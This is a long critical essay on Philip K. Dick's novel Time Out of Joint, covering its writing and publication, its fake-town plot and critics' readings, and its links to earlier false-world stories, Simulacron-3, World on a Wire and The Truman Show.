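# Philip K. Dick's Time Out of Joint (1959) as a forerunner of simulated-reality stories and the simulation argument

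## How Dick came to write a novel about a fake town, 1941 to 1959

*Time Out of Joint* is a novel by the American writer Philip K. Dick (1928–1982), published by J. B. Lippincott in 1959. Its hero, Ragle Gumm, lives with his sister and brother-in-law in a quiet American town in what he takes to be the 1950s, and earns his living by winning a daily newspaper contest called "Where Will the Little Green Man Be Next?" The town, known as Old Town, is a fake. It is really the late 1990s, Earth is at war with its colonists on the Moon, and the military uses Gumm's contest entries to predict where the next missiles will land.

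In 1958 Dick was a science fiction writer who wanted to publish realist novels. Ace Books, a paperback house, had published all his novels so far. Patrick Clark, in *The Secret of the Soft-Drink Stand Explained at Last!*, counts five full-length realist novels that Dick wrote between 1955 and 1957 and two more in 1958, and no publisher took any of them. In 1957 Dick announced that he was giving up science fiction, but that June he admitted to the editor Anthony Boucher that he was thinking of "ONE MORE S.F. NOVEL, to end it all so to speak". Clark thinks Dick returned to science fiction for the money, since it was the only work he could sell.

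Dick's unsold realist novels influenced *Time Out of Joint*. Most of it concerns a grocery store, a mortgaged house, a tiresome couple next door and a flirtation at the swimming pool. Yves Potin (1998), in *Four Levels of Reality in Philip K. Dick's Time Out of Joint*, estimates that only the last sixty of some 250 pages deal with a science-fiction world. The Australian critic Bruce Gillespie, quoted at length on the fans' reference page *Time Out of Joint*, thinks the novel works because it mixes realism with science fiction. A realist novel has to take the ordinary world as given, and Gillespie thinks Dick did not believe in that world enough to do so convincingly.

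### Fabricated worlds and computed ones

Old Town is a fabricated reality, a physical environment staged to deceive the real people who live in it. A computer simulation is a world that a computer generates, and the computer may generate its inhabitants too. The two are easy to confuse because in both cases people mistake an artificial world for the ordinary one. But a person in a fabricated town has a body and a past that do not depend on the town, and can in principle drive away. The people in charge have to put up buildings, keep a staff and watch the roads. A simulated person may have no body outside the simulation and no way to leave it.

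The difference matters because readers now compare the novel with the simulation argument, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2003. Bostrom argued that at least one of three propositions is true, and the third is that we almost certainly live in a computer simulation. Dick's town, by contrast, is a physical place, and its residents, about 1,600 of them, are real people. In one famous scene that fits badly with this, a soft-drink stand dissolves in front of Gumm and leaves a slip of paper behind. In Black Gate's *Recomplicated Realities*, the reviewer Mark R. Kelly asks why a stand would dissolve in a physical town, and guesses that Dick had written much of the book before he worked out how to explain it.

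Dick's own vocabulary is no guide here, because by "simulated" he evidently meant staged. In private notes from about 1977 he calls the novel's world "simulated deliberately", and in another note he writes of a "cunningly fabricated delusion". Frank Bertrand compiled a collection of Dick's remarks on the novel in date order, which the fanzine Simulacrum Meltdown printed in 2001.

### Earlier false worlds

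By 1958 the idea had already appeared in Robert Heinlein's story "They", which the magazine *Unknown* printed in April 1941. A patient in a mental institution believes that he is one of the few real beings in existence, and that the others made the rest of the universe to deceive him. He argues with his psychiatrist and looks for proof. The last page reveals to the reader, but not to him, that he is right. Heinlein's story therefore already has a universe-wide deception aimed at one man, whom everybody treats as mad although he is sane. A godlike being called the Glaroon runs the conspiracy, but Heinlein never explains why.

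In "The Tunnel under the World", published in *Galaxy* in January 1955, Frederik Pohl supplied a commercial motive for faking an ordinary American town. Guy Burckhardt wakes on June 15 from a nightmare about an explosion, in a town full of loud advertising for brands he does not know. The next morning it is June 15 again. He eventually learns that the explosion was real and killed the whole town. An advertising executive has rebuilt the town on a tabletop and filled it with miniature robots that carry the memories of the dead, so that he can test campaigns on them. Each night his employees erase the robots' memories of the day. In one respect Pohl's story is closer than Dick's novel to later stories about computed people, because Burckhardt is a manufactured copy with no earlier life he could return to.

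A third ingredient came from A. E. van Vogt, whose novel *The World of Null-A* has a character with implanted false memories. Dick acknowledged this debt to the interviewer Charles Platt, saying that a lot of his writing that looked like the product of LSD was "really the result of taking Van Vogt seriously", and that the thought that people might not be who they remember being had fascinated him. None of the remarks in Bertrand's collection mentions Heinlein or Pohl. Their stories are forerunners with the same central idea, and Dick may well have read both, but this evidence doesn't show that he drew on them.

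Dick had also explored the subject in his own earlier fiction. Barlow's *Controlling Worlds And Fictions* describes his story "Small Town" (1953), in which a frustrated man named Verne Haskel builds a replica of his own town around the model railway in his basement, and two other characters end up inside his fantasy. In *Eye in the Sky* (1957), an accident at a particle accelerator drops eight people onto a concrete floor, and while they lie there they pass through one another's private worlds. They enter the world of a religious crank, where angels intervene and prayer brings money, and then that of a prim woman who abolishes whatever offends her, from cats to the air. Clark sees the novelty of *Time Out of Joint* in the fact that "someone is doing it on purpose," whereas nobody planned the worlds in *Eye in the Sky*.

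Critics disagree about how much the novel owes to *The Cosmic Puppets*, which Dick had reworked in 1957 from a magazine story, "A Glass of Darkness". In it, a man returns to his home town after many years, finds everything changed, reads in the local newspaper's archive that he died as a child, and cannot leave. The fans' page on *Time Out of Joint* describes the two books as closely related and suggests that the rewrite may have turned Dick's mind to false towns. Potin calls the links only apparent. In *The Cosmic Puppets* the reader begins to doubt because the hero does, whereas in the later novel the reader can see that something is wrong before the characters notice anything.

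The opening chapter supports Potin. In Perlego's e-book of *Time Out of Joint*, Gumm's brother-in-law, Vic Nielson, sits in a café with a Book-of-the-Month Club brochure. The current selection is *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, "By an author he had never heard of: Harriet Beecher Stowe". His companion thinks he might like it. Neither man finds it odd that an antislavery novel from 1852 is being offered as a new book.

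Dick, then, already had most of the elements of his novel. He added a full-size town in the ordinary material world, inhabited by real people, most of whom are as deceived as the hero, and he made the hero indispensable. Pohl's advertiser could test his campaigns on anyone, but the government in Dick's novel has built a town to keep Gumm working because nobody else can do what he does.

### The light cord

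In 1979 Dick described to Platt a scene in which a man reaches in the dark for a bathroom light cord, finds a wall switch instead, and cannot remember ever having had a bathroom with a cord. "Now, that actually happened to me," he said, "and it was what caused me to write the book." A private note from 1978, in Simulacrum Meltdown, gives the same origin. Dick gave both accounts some twenty years after the event, and his memory of the novel was not perfect, since in 1970 he had to ask a correspondent whether its false world was the fifties or the thirties. A letter from 1960, much closer to the time, adds that the basic idea took him "years to work out". That is compatible with the anecdote if the incident started him thinking and he worked out the plot much later.

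The incident is a small anomaly that does not fit the person's understanding of the world. The person moves as if in a room they do not remember. Dick said he was trying to "account for the diversity of worlds that people live in", and that he had not yet read Heraclitus, in whose work he later found a distinction between the private world and the shared one.

Accounts differ about who reaches for the light cord. Dick said it was "the protagonist", which should mean Gumm, and Glenn (2023), in *Semiopunk (9)*, names Gumm. Potin names Vic, as does Brian Davies in *Plot Summary of Philip K. Dick's Time Out Of Joint*, where Vic has gone to the bathroom for indigestion pills. The novel's wording shows that it is Vic. The man in the scene runs through every light he can think of, "In his house, at the store, at friends' houses", and Vic works in a store, while Gumm spends his days on the contest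 in the living room. Dick's slip does not undermine his story about the book's origin, but the difference matters a good deal to the plot. Because the man is Vic, a second person has noticed something wrong, so Gumm's suspicions cannot be merely a symptom of his own illness.

### Ace, Lippincott and the first reviews

Dick told Eleanor Dimoff, an editor at Harcourt, Brace, that he wrote *Time Out of Joint* in two weeks and spent two more proofreading and retyping it. His agents, the Scott Meredith Literary Agency, received the manuscript on April 7, 1958, and sent it to Ace.

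Clark prints two conflicting accounts of what happened at Ace. Donald Wollheim, the editor there, recalled that he accepted the book but that the publisher, A. A. Wyn, wanted a rewrite because he disliked "things like the 'soft drink stand' that disappears". Before Wyn's list of suggestions reached Dick, Lippincott telephoned the agency to say that it was starting a science-fiction line, and the agency sent it the manuscript, which Wollheim said was "how we lost Philip K. Dick".

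Dick gave differing accounts of Wollheim's response to the novel. In a 1975 letter he said that Wollheim "rejected it furiously". A year later he wrote only that Wollheim had wanted substantial revisions and that Lippincott had bought the book in the meantime. By 1981 he was describing the longest and angriest letter he had ever had from an editor, in which Wollheim told him to keep only the last chapter, with its war on the Moon, and build the novel back from there. All of this is recollection from long afterwards, but Dick and Wollheim agree that Ace asked for major changes and that Lippincott took the book more or less as it stood, though Dick remembered strengthening the ending at Lippincott's request.

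Dick also called the novel "a really perilous gamble" because, he said, Wollheim was never going to buy it. Clark disagrees and thinks Dick certainly meant the book for Ace. The agency sent it to Ace first, which supports Clark's view, although Dick maintained that it went there by mistake.

Lippincott paid $750, which Dick said was less than Ace would have paid. But it was his first sale to a hardcover house, and his agent announced it by telegram. The science-fiction line seems to have come to nothing, at least for this book, since Lippincott published it in the spring of 1959 as "a novel of menace", in effect a thriller. According to Glenn, Dick hoped the book would get him out of the science-fiction ghetto, but it sold poorly. The British magazine *New Worlds* ran an abridged serial in three issues from December 1959 to February 1960. Clark says many American readers did not see the novel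 until Belmont issued a paperback in 1965.

The thriller label did not win over the general press either. Clark records two reviews, both in science-fiction magazines. Pohl, who had published his own fake-town story four years earlier, reviewed the book in the November 1959 issue of *If*. He praised a "masterful opening" and the first hundred-odd pages, but complained that the book "doesn't exactly end. It disintegrates." P. Schuyler Miller was warmer in the January 1960 issue of *Astounding*. He called it "good, hard-shell science fiction" and thought that an unsuspecting mystery reader might be caught before noticing what kind of book it was. He compared Gumm to a film extra, with the whole cast of Cecil B. DeMille's *The Ten Commandments* rehearsed to convince him alone that he is an Egyptian labourer.

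Dick said little about the novel for years, but later came to see it as central to his work. In 1977 he noticed a parallel with his visionary experience of early 1974, when he became convinced that the real date was around AD 70. In the novel, the real date is later than it appears, rather than earlier. In September 1981 he told Gregg Rickman in an interview that this was the first of his novels "in which the entire world is fake", and that the same premise lay behind essentially everything he wrote.

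*Eye in the Sky* and *The Cosmic Puppets* were both in print by 1958, but Dick considered *Time Out of Joint* the first because its reader is inside the false world from page one. *Eye in the Sky* starts in the real California and leaves it only after an accident, and the hero of *The Cosmic Puppets* comes to his false town from elsewhere. *Time Out of Joint* opens in Old Town, in the produce department of Vic's store. Dick was less careful in the 1978 notes that Simulacrum Meltdown reprints, where he groups the novel with *Eye in the Sky*, *The Three Stigmata of Palmer Eldritch*, *Ubik* and *A Maze of Death* as one book written over and over, whose characters are "all out cold & lying around together on the floor". That describes *Eye in the Sky* fairly well, but the people of Old Town are awake and going about their daily lives.

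## How the town deceives Ragle Gumm and how he finds out

Dick doesn't reveal why Old Town exists until the last chapter, but the plot is easier to follow if one knows the reason from the start. Before the story opens, Ragle Gumm had made a fortune by predicting fashions in women's hats and invested it in manufacturing synthetic aluminium. Then war broke out between Earth's government, which opposes travel to other planets, and the Lunatics, the novel's name for the Moon colonists and their supporters. Gumm found that he could predict where Lunatic missiles would land. He thought it his patriotic duty to do so, and he saved a great many lives. Krabbenhoft (2000), in *Uses of Madness in Cervantes and Philip K. Dick*, traces his change of heart to a trip to Venus that he took to get away from the strain. On the voyage he decided that the Lunatics were fighting out of the same desire for freedom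 that had always driven people to migrate.

After that he could not bear to keep predicting for a side he now thought wrong, or to stop and let people die whom he could have saved. He escaped into what one of the town's managers calls a "withdrawal psychosis", retreating in his mind to the late 1950s, when he was an infant. The government still needed his predictions, so it built a town to fit his delusion and kept collecting them there.

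### The contest and the town

Each answer Gumm sends to the local newspaper, the *Gazette*, is really a missile forecast, but he believes that a mistake can only lose him a prize. He works on the contest for eight to ten hours a day, with notebooks, intricate mathematics and plenty of warm beer. Lowery, who visits as the newspaper's representative and knows the contest's purpose, remarks that Gumm's approach is aesthetic rather than rational, which would explain why nobody else can learn it. Clark complains that Gumm receives no military data, only his own old entries and charts, and wonders whether he can see the future. Dick never settles the point. When a Lunatic agent suggests near the end that the talent is occult, Gumm answers that it may be artistic. Potin develops that answer, arguing that Gumm stands for artists in general, whose work looks useless to their neighbours. He is responding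 to the critic Umberto Rossi, who read the novel as the private revenge of an ill-paid science fiction writer. Potin grants that Rossi has a case but points out that Gumm differs from Dick in age and trade, and likes beer, which Dick hated.

Lowery also lies to Gumm about the contest results, so Gumm believes he is better at it than he is. Clark asks why the government carries on if the forecasts have become so poor. Presumably even a forecast that is only sometimes right is worth having when the missiles carry hydrogen bombs.

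The Seabees, the US Navy's construction battalions, built Old Town as a composite of several old towns that had been blown up early in the war. The houses where Gumm and his neighbours live and the shops they use are complete, but beyond them there are only false fronts and scaffolding. The fullest description of the scenery comes from a sudden intuition by Margo, the woman Gumm takes for his sister. She senses the townspeople on a stage with painted houses and painted people behind them, and her son Sammy alone in a classroom with a tape in place of the teacher. Margo does not know the truth about the town, so some of this may be her imagination.

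Nearly all the residents are volunteers who let the army make them forget their former lives. Dick is vague about the method, but his characters mention training "on a nonrational level" and the brainwashing that Earth uses on enemy prisoners. The army also rearranged their families. In Old Town, Margo is married to Vic Nielson, but her real husband is Bill Black, a neighbour who knows the secret. She and Black have two daughters outside the town whom she no longer remembers. Sammy really is Vic's son, but his mother is outside too, and Black cannot recall whether her name is Betty or Barbara. June, who passes for Black's wife, is there because she is attractive and may help keep Gumm content.

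Clark wonders why the army brainwashed the whole town when loyal staff could have acted their parts. But actors would have to stay in character for years, even at home, while people who believe the town is real cannot reveal that it is fake. Only a few minders, such as Black and Lowery, need to know the truth.

The volunteers agreed to this beforehand, though Margo cannot change her mind about an agreement she has forgotten, and Sammy is a child. Gumm never agreed. In the government's favour, his forecasts protect people from nuclear attack, he used to make them willingly, and he was already deluded when it stepped in. But he had decided that Earth was in the wrong, and the contest tricks him into work he could no longer bring himself to do knowingly. Potin also notes that, as the book reveals late on, Gumm was conditioned too, to strengthen his withdrawal, so the government was prolonging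 his illness as well as making use of it.

Krabbenhoft compares Gumm's handlers with the Duke and Duchess in the second part of *Don Quixote*, who stage elaborate adventures for the mad knight because they are bored. He argues more broadly that Gumm, like Don Quixote, created his own delusion. Don Quixote took his from novels of chivalry, and the people around him then acted it out. "He gave us the idea for all this," the manager says of Gumm. Krabbenhoft is right about the setting, but he goes too far when he calls the town a projection of Gumm's insanity "down to the last detail". The government added the contest and the false marriages. Gumm was also ill when he had the idea, so having it did not amount to consent.

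### What Gumm can and cannot prove

In the third chapter, Gumm is in the park with June Black and walks down to a soft-drink stand for a beer. He puts fifty cents on the counter, and the coin sinks through the wood. "It's happening to me again," he thinks. The stand and the man behind the counter break up into molecules and disappear, leaving a slip of paper printed with the words SOFT-DRINK STAND. Gumm adds it to a box of others he has collected, which read "door", "factory building", "highway", "drinking fountain" and "bowl of flowers".

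The slips stay in the box afterwards, and Sammy finds more on his own, neither of which would be expected if Gumm were simply hallucinating. They are good evidence that something is wrong outside Gumm's head, but nothing on them suggests a war or a government plot. Gumm instead draws on Bishop Berkeley, the eighteenth-century philosopher who denied that matter exists apart from minds, and decides that "Word is reality," at least for human beings.

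Sammy's slips, some old magazines and a telephone book all come from the Ruins, a stretch of waste ground in the town. The magazines have photographs of Marilyn Monroe, evidently a famous actress, but Gumm, Vic and Margo have never heard of her. The telephone book lists dealers in Chevrolets, Plymouths and De Sotos but none in Tuckers, which are common on the streets of Old Town. In reality, the Tucker never went into mass production. These things do not match the America Gumm knows, but they could be a hoax, and he cannot tell from them which America is real. Still, when Margo suggests that somebody is duping them, the idea strikes Gumm so forcibly that he gives up a plan to go away for a rest.

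According to a fans' chapter summary, *New to Philip K. Dick?*, the telephone book also has several numbers for a firm named Ragle Gumm Inc., which ties the puzzle to him personally. Krabbenhoft takes the book to be a relic of the real 1959, but Gumm was an infant then. Either the book is from a later date, or somebody doctored it, or Dick lost track of the dates. When Black hears about the find, he correctly speculates that someone planted it. Mrs. Keitelbein, a neighbour who organises civil defence classes, is a Lunatic agent, and she and her son Walter have been leaving such things for Gumm to find.

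Vic meanwhile tries a small psychological experiment on the staff of his store, and they all react in much the same way. Potin suspects that they are dummies, but people who had been through the same conditioning might well respond alike. On the bus home, Vic fixes his attention on one point, and the sides of the bus turn transparent. He sees a hollow frame of metal struts, with scarecrow-like figures propped on a plank and no other real person aboard except the driver.

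Krabbenhoft quotes this passage and attributes the experience to Gumm. Potin, Clark and the fans' summary attribute it to Vic, and they must be right, since it happens on Vic's way home from the store. Clark doubts that Vic literally sees the scarecrows and thinks his conditioning lapses for a moment, letting him intuitively grasp that the town is fake.

Old Town has no ordinary radios, but Sammy builds a crystal set. Once he has run an aerial the length of the yard, it picks up military traffic that the authorities would not want residents to hear. Through the headphones, Gumm hears a voice tell a pilot overhead, "you're looking down at Ragle Gumm himself". This is the strongest evidence so far, because it shows that strangers outside the town know who he is and where he lives. But Gumm sees at once that a man with paranoid delusions might expect to hear just this. He reproaches himself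 for imagining that he is "the center of a vast effort of millions of men and women" and decides that he is psychotic.

Gumm is ill, and the government really has built a world around him. A belief is a symptom because of how a person comes to hold it, so it can be a symptom and still be true. Gumm is reasonable to distrust himself, since most people who hear their names in radio traffic are unwell, and even an accurate description of his situation sounds like a delusion. He does exaggerate his importance, though. In the same passage he imagines himself as the object of the entire cosmic process, when he is important only to one town and one war.

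He runs away alone that night. A cab driver deceives him. At the bus station he stands in a queue that never moves, and at a roadside bar he notices too few cars outside for all the customers. Potin thinks that the people in the queue and the bar are mostly dummies, like those on Vic's bus, and that Gumm's conditioning makes him see a crowd. Bad luck and panic could explain any one of these obstacles. Potin attributes the failure to Gumm's lack of a companion to confirm what he sees, which leaves him unable to tell a discovery from a delusion.

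He ends up at the house of a Mrs. Kesselman, where he sees himself on television and finds a copy of *Time* with his picture on the cover as Man of the Year for 1996. Another magazine photograph shows one of his factories. A newspaper in the house is dated May 10, 1997. His pursuers then drug him and take him home, and afterward he remembers the visit only very faintly.

Potin believes the Kesselmans are government agents who are toying with Gumm. Krabbenhoft identifies Mrs. Kesselman as Mrs. Keitelbein under another name, who has laid these things out to jog Gumm's memory. Krabbenhoft's version makes better sense, because the government would be foolish to show Gumm the *Time* cover. Potin objects that the magazine contains propaganda, but a genuine magazine could contain propaganda no matter who left it on the table. Krabbenhoft's version also resolves one of Clark's complaints, that the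 Lunatics hide old copies of *Look* in a ruin instead of showing Gumm the *Time* cover. If Krabbenhoft is right, they do show it to him. He suggests that they are cautious elsewhere because they fear that too much truth at once would drive Gumm deeper into psychosis.

The sources also differ over the year. Potin and Clark put the real date at 1998, as does the publisher's blurb for the 2002 Vintage edition of *Time Out of Joint*. But besides the newspaper of May 1997, the story includes an issue of *Time* dated April 7, 1997, which Krabbenhoft describes as the latest. Dates inside the story are better evidence than a blurb, so 1997 is probably correct. By then Gumm had spent about two and a half years in Old Town, so he was already there throughout the year for which *Time* honoured him. Potin notes that the official story put him in a Peruvian village.

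Back in Old Town, Gumm attends one of Mrs. Keitelbein's classes, where Walter shows him a model of a factory. "I know every inch of that," Gumm thinks. The factory is one of his own. The other clues had shown him that the town was false, but this one brings back part of his real life, much as Vic had reached by habit for a light cord he didn't consciously remember. Gumm's feeling of familiarity would not by itself convince anybody else, but Vic has had his own experience on the bus and agrees to go with him.

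This time the two men steal a truck and put a sticker on it with the government's slogan, "One Happy World". They drive along a highway with an unfamiliar surface to a cold, dark city where people use plastic money and the teenagers have filed teeth. Because both men see it, Gumm no longer has to suspect that he is imagining things. He still does not know why Old Town exists. The names and faces of his earlier life begin to come back only when Mrs. Keitelbein gives him a magazine to read.

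Ragle might never have got that far without the Lunatics. They planted the telephone book and magazines in the Ruins, made the model, and probably arranged the Kesselman house. The radio voice and Vic's experience on the bus were lapses in the deception itself.

### The stand that turned into a word

None of this explains the soft-drink stand, because there is only a label underneath it. Painted scenery and brainwashing could account for Vic's bus, where the illusion covers a cheap physical object of about the right size.

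Clark discusses a suggestion by a reader, Stephen Wright, that the slips are cues. The army would have left a label wherever it wanted conditioned people to see an object, to save the cost of building one. Clark replies that Gumm sees the stand from too far away to read a slip of paper. He adds that it would be absurd to save money on a bowl of flowers, and that with 1,600 people available, the army could have put one of them behind a real counter. The child with the candy bar is also a problem for the theory, because if the stand was imaginary, either the candy or the child was too.

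Potin proposes a metaphysical answer. He distinguishes four levels of reality in the novel, roughly the word that underlies all things, the false 1950s, the backstage zone at the edge of town, and the dictatorship outside. He argues that psychosis lets Gumm see the deepest level, which is language. Some of the text supports this. Just before the stand vanishes, Gumm is wondering whether the Word or the Deed came first, and when he later hands Vic the slips, he says, "I give you the real". Potin also argues that Gumm loses this kind of insight as his illness lifts.

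But Sammy is not psychotic, and he finds slips as well. Gumm himself allows that God may reach objects while people reach only words, which suggests that words are a human limitation and not what the world is made of. Rossi calls this position nominalism, and Potin has to argue that it is Gumm's view and not the novel's. Potin concedes that the theme is minor in this novel and looks to Dick's later novels for a firmer doctrine. His reading gives the scene a meaning but does not explain how a slip of printed paper ended up in a park the army had built.

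Clark himself thinks the slips have no explanation, because Dick had a superb image, was writing in a hurry, and never found a reason for it. In a 1969 letter, Dick described starting with an idea that had popped into his head and working out the plot last. Clark admits that the letter concerns later books and that no notes for *Time Out of Joint* survive. He also exaggerates when he says that Dick drops the subject. The slips return in chapter eleven, when Gumm gives them to Vic, although Dick still doesn't explain them.

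Clark also speculates, for fun, that the world of the 1990s is a second fake and that a lost ending would have exposed it. He points to two signs outside Old Town, one for an agricultural inspection station and one for a pharmacy, printed in the same block capitals as the slips. But neither sign turns into paper, novelists often print signs in capitals, and Clark says he has no evidence for a longer version. His simpler explanation fits the text best. It is that the stand belongs to a stranger kind of false world than the one Dick finally described, and that Dick kept both kinds in the novel.

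### Gumm leaves and Vic goes back

Once Gumm remembers everything, he again faces the choice that drove him mad. This time he joins the Lunatics and boards a ship for the Moon. Krabbenhoft enjoys the pun that Gumm becomes a Lunatic as he recovers his sanity. Potin admires the decision as that of an adult who has stayed true to his childhood dreams. Potin also accepts that nobody will now be able to predict where the next missile will fall, and expects that Earth will have to surrender. People may die before it does, which Gumm once could not face.

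Vic has seen the same city and heard the same explanation, but he asks to go back. Potin thinks he is incapable of a personal opinion and prefers a comfortable lie to responsibility for his own life. That seems harsh. Vic supports Earth in the war and volunteered for Old Town before anyone had tampered with his memory, so he may be returning to his own side. His return is still strange, because Margo is not his wife and his real wife lives somewhere outside the town. The novel ends with Walter Keitelbein at the hatch of the spaceship, and Dick does not say whether the army will keep the town open now that Gumm has gone.

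## From the novel to The Truman Show and after, 1960 to 2026

### A town inside a computer

Gumm can leave Old Town in a stolen truck because he has a physical body, which Doug Hall, the hero of Daniel F. Galouye's novel *Simulacron-3* (1964), lacks. Hall runs a polling firm with a new computer that simulates a population. The firm can predict public opinion by watching how the simulated people react instead of surveying the public.

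Yoke (2019) summarises the plot in *Counterfeit World by Daniel F. Galouye*, which uses the novel's British title. People and objects vanish around Hall, somebody tries to kill him, and an old friend diagnoses paranoia. Then one of the simulated people who serve as the firm's contacts inside the simulator escapes into the body of Hall's assistant. Hall realises that his own world must also have a contact, working for operators in a higher world. Jinx, the woman he loves, finally tells him that she is a projection from that world. Hall is an electronic copy of the operator there, a man she once loved who has become a sadist.

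Simulated people are far more vulnerable to those who control their world than the people of Old Town are. When Gumm sees too much, the army has to chase him, drug him and drive him home. Hall's operator can erase the whole world, and Hall expects him to do it now that a simulated man knows the truth. Nor can Hall escape by driving away. When he is fatally wounded, Jinx switches him with the operator, who dies in the simulation while Hall wakes in a human body. The new world looks almost exactly like the old one. Clark could suggest only for fun that Gumm's 1990s were a second fake, but Hall has good reason to wonder whether his new world is also simulated, because he has been wrong before.

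Both false worlds exist to produce forecasts. The army relies on one gifted man for them, while Hall's firm uses a crowd in which no one person is essential.

Nothing shows that Galouye had read Dick. *World on a Wire*, a Criterion Collection essay on the first film of the book, suggests that *Time Out of Joint* is "perhaps its only novelistic precedent". Matthew Cheney, writing in Strange Horizons, says only that he wouldn't be surprised if Galouye had known the novel at least vaguely. *Galouye, Daniel F*, an entry in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, instead calls the book, in a sense, a novel-length reworking of Pohl's "The Tunnel under the World". Pohl's story is the better match because its townspeople are also manufactured and also exist for market research. Galouye sold a story to *Galaxy* in 1959, four years after it printed Pohl's, so he may well have been reading the magazine.

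Rainer Werner Fassbinder filmed *Simulacron-3* in forty-four days as *World on a Wire* (1973), a two-part production for West German television. MoMA quotes him calling it "a very beautiful story" about a world in which computers can project people. He renamed the hero Fred Stiller and filled the sets with mirrors. Some of the people around Stiller behave oddly. The reviewer in Film Freak Central's *Welt am Draht* (2012) describes a bartender who stands like a waxwork until he suddenly lunges forward to offer a cocktail, but suspects that Fassbinder may simply be making fun of a cold society. People can behave mechanically for many reasons, which was also the weakness of Vic's experiment on the staff of his store.

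Fassbinder's researchers watch their simulated people on a bank of television screens. Stiller says they are "like people on TV dancing for us", and the critic for The Criterion Collection takes the computer as a metaphor for film and television, with the director as programmer. In this respect *World on a Wire* is closer to *The Truman Show* than Dick's novel is, because Gumm's handlers want his answers and have no interest in watching him live. Cheney also doubts that the ending is happy, because if Stiller has really escaped, he and his lover have collaborated in a murder.

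Few people could see the film between its first broadcast and its restoration in 2010. Its cinematographer, Michael Ballhaus, remained interested in the story and became executive producer of a second version, *The Thirteenth Floor* (1999). It came out a few months after the Wachowskis' *The Matrix*, which Cheney thinks handled similar ideas with more panache.

### Jameson on the fifties

Dick set Old Town, his false town, in the 1950s, the present of his first readers. By 1989, when the American critic Fredric Jameson wrote about the novel in his essay "Nostalgia for the Present", film-makers liked to recreate that decade. The essay, reprinted in *Postmodernism, or, The Cultural Logic of Late Capitalism* (Jameson, 1991), begins with a list of what the novel evokes, including neighbours, parent-teacher associations, contests, favourite television programmes and satellites overhead. Jameson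 calls these things stereotypes, which people later took for the decade itself, and thinks that many of them came from the decade's own television. His list also includes Marilyn Monroe, which is slightly misleading because, although she is in the novel, nobody in Old Town has heard of her.

Jameson argues that readers must interpret Gumm's situation in two ways at once. The government built the town to trick him into war work, so the novel is a nightmare about mind control that expresses a collective fear of where society is heading. But Gumm had already fled the war into the comforts of his childhood, and the town gives him what he wanted. On that reading, the novel is a wish for a simpler, more human life, a "small-town Utopia" in the North American frontier tradition.

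The ending supports Jameson's reading more strongly than he says. Gumm and Vic learn the same facts, but Gumm leaves, which fits the nightmare in that reading, while Vic asks to go back, which fits the wish.

He also reads the novel as a picture of Eisenhower's America, a contented home town surrounded by the menace of world communism. This reading is less convincing. If Dick was depicting the Cold War, he did not depict it as most Americans saw it. The threat comes from colonists who want the freedom to travel, the government at home is a dictatorship, and the hero changes sides.

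Jameson's larger claim is that the novel works like the future anterior, the tense of "will have been". A reader in 1959 begins what looks like a realistic story about the present, then discovers that it is a reconstruction made in 1997. For a moment the reader sees the present as people later will, as a period with a date and a style. Jameson thinks the prediction of 1997 matters very little in itself and is there to turn the 1950s into a memory. "The fifties is a thing, but a thing that we can build," he writes, comparing Dick's procedure to model-making.

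That effect depends on readers not knowing too early what kind of book they have. Casado Gallegos (2019), in *Futuro anterior*, a thesis that takes its title from Jameson's idea, describes how the book first reads as realism, then seems like fantasy when objects vanish, and can be recognised as science fiction only in the final chapters. Readers therefore move from genre to genre as Gumm works his way out of the town. Modern readers cannot have quite the same experience, since both the 1950s and 1997 are now in the past, but Jameson maintains that they can still feel the change and imagine it happening to their own time.

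### The film that Warner Bros. did not make

Hollywood was interested in the novel in the same years. Newsletter notes on the fans' page *Time Out of Joint*, evidently from about 1989, report that Warner Bros. had held an option on the novel for a few years. Sam Hamm, who co-wrote *Batman*, had written a screenplay with Mike Duncan and placed it with Guber-Peters, the producers of that film. Sony then hired the two producers to run Columbia Pictures, lawsuits followed, and the writer of the notes did not know the project's status. No studio appears to have filmed the novel as of 2026.

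Hamm's script matters to the history of *The Truman Show* because it existed before Andrew Niccol, the film's writer, put his own idea on paper in 1991. At about this time, Niccol was living in London and Penguin was selling the novel in Britain. He could easily have come across the book, and conceivably the script, but this doesn't show that he did.

### Old Town and Seahaven

In Peter Weir's *The Truman Show* (1998), Truman Burbank sells insurance in Seahaven, an island town that is really an enormous sound stage. Hidden cameras have broadcast his life around the clock since he was born. Seahaven is a fabricated reality, like Old Town. None of its people are computed, and Truman can reach its edge by boat.

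The army needs Gumm to work every day, whereas Truman only has to live where viewers can see him while the actors around him advertise products. Christof, who created the show, still believes that he has done Truman good. Vice's *The Truman Show as Critique of the Surveillance State* quotes him as saying that he has given Truman a normal life and that the outside world is "the sick place". In The Christian Science Monitor's *Cautionary tales about a near future*, Niccol speculated that the producers of a real version might take a child from a poor country and convince themselves that they were doing the child a favour. Dick's government has a stronger excuse than Christof, since Gumm's answers save lives.

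Almost everybody in Old Town is deceived along with Gumm, whereas everybody in Seahaven except Truman is acting. Weir's film thus has the arrangement that Clark thought Dick's army should have used, and the actors prove hard to control. One of them tries to warn Truman, and in scenes that Weir shot but that were later cut, Truman's best friend, Marlon, has doubts about his part. According to Looper's *The Untold Truth Of The Truman Show*, Marlon recognises the runaway Truman in one of these scenes and walks away without turning him in.

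Weir reveals the show at the start of the film, so viewers watch Truman discover what they already know. They are in the same position as the show's own public, and can feel some guilt about enjoying it. Dick keeps his readers almost as ignorant as Gumm, so they have more reason to feel deceived.

Gumm entered his false world as an adult, with a career and a political conviction behind him, and he recovers his memory of that past. The producers put Truman, an orphan, on air at birth, so he can discover that his world is false but has no earlier life to remember.

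The illusions in Time Out of Joint and The Truman Show break down in similar ways. A studio lamp falls out of Truman's sky, and his car radio picks up the crew as they follow him along the street, much as Gumm hears people talking about him on Sammy's crystal set. In both towns the managers also make travel difficult. Gumm waits in a bus queue that never moves. Truman sees a travel agent's poster of an aeroplane struck by lightning, and the producers have staged his father's drowning to make him afraid of the water. The main difference is that Gumm really is ill, so he has more reason than Truman to doubt his own mind.

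Truman leaves through a door in the painted sky, after Christof has nearly killed him with an artificial storm. The sociologist Joshua Gamson read the door as a fantasy of privacy. In *Leave me alone!*, Gamson (1998) describes Truman stepping into "a private darkness" where nobody can watch, record or sell his life. Niccol thought the story might simply be about leaving home. Gumm's departure is a political act, and people on Earth may die because of it, whereas Truman owes the outside world nothing and his viewers lose only a programme.

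Niccol originally wrote a sourer ending, he recalled in BFI's *How we made The Truman Show*. Truman went through the sky into a souvenir shop full of cardboard cut-outs of himself and joined a studio tour, where the guide told him facts about his life that he did not know. That version is closer to Dick's novel, whose hero sees himself on the cover of *Time* before he knows who he is.

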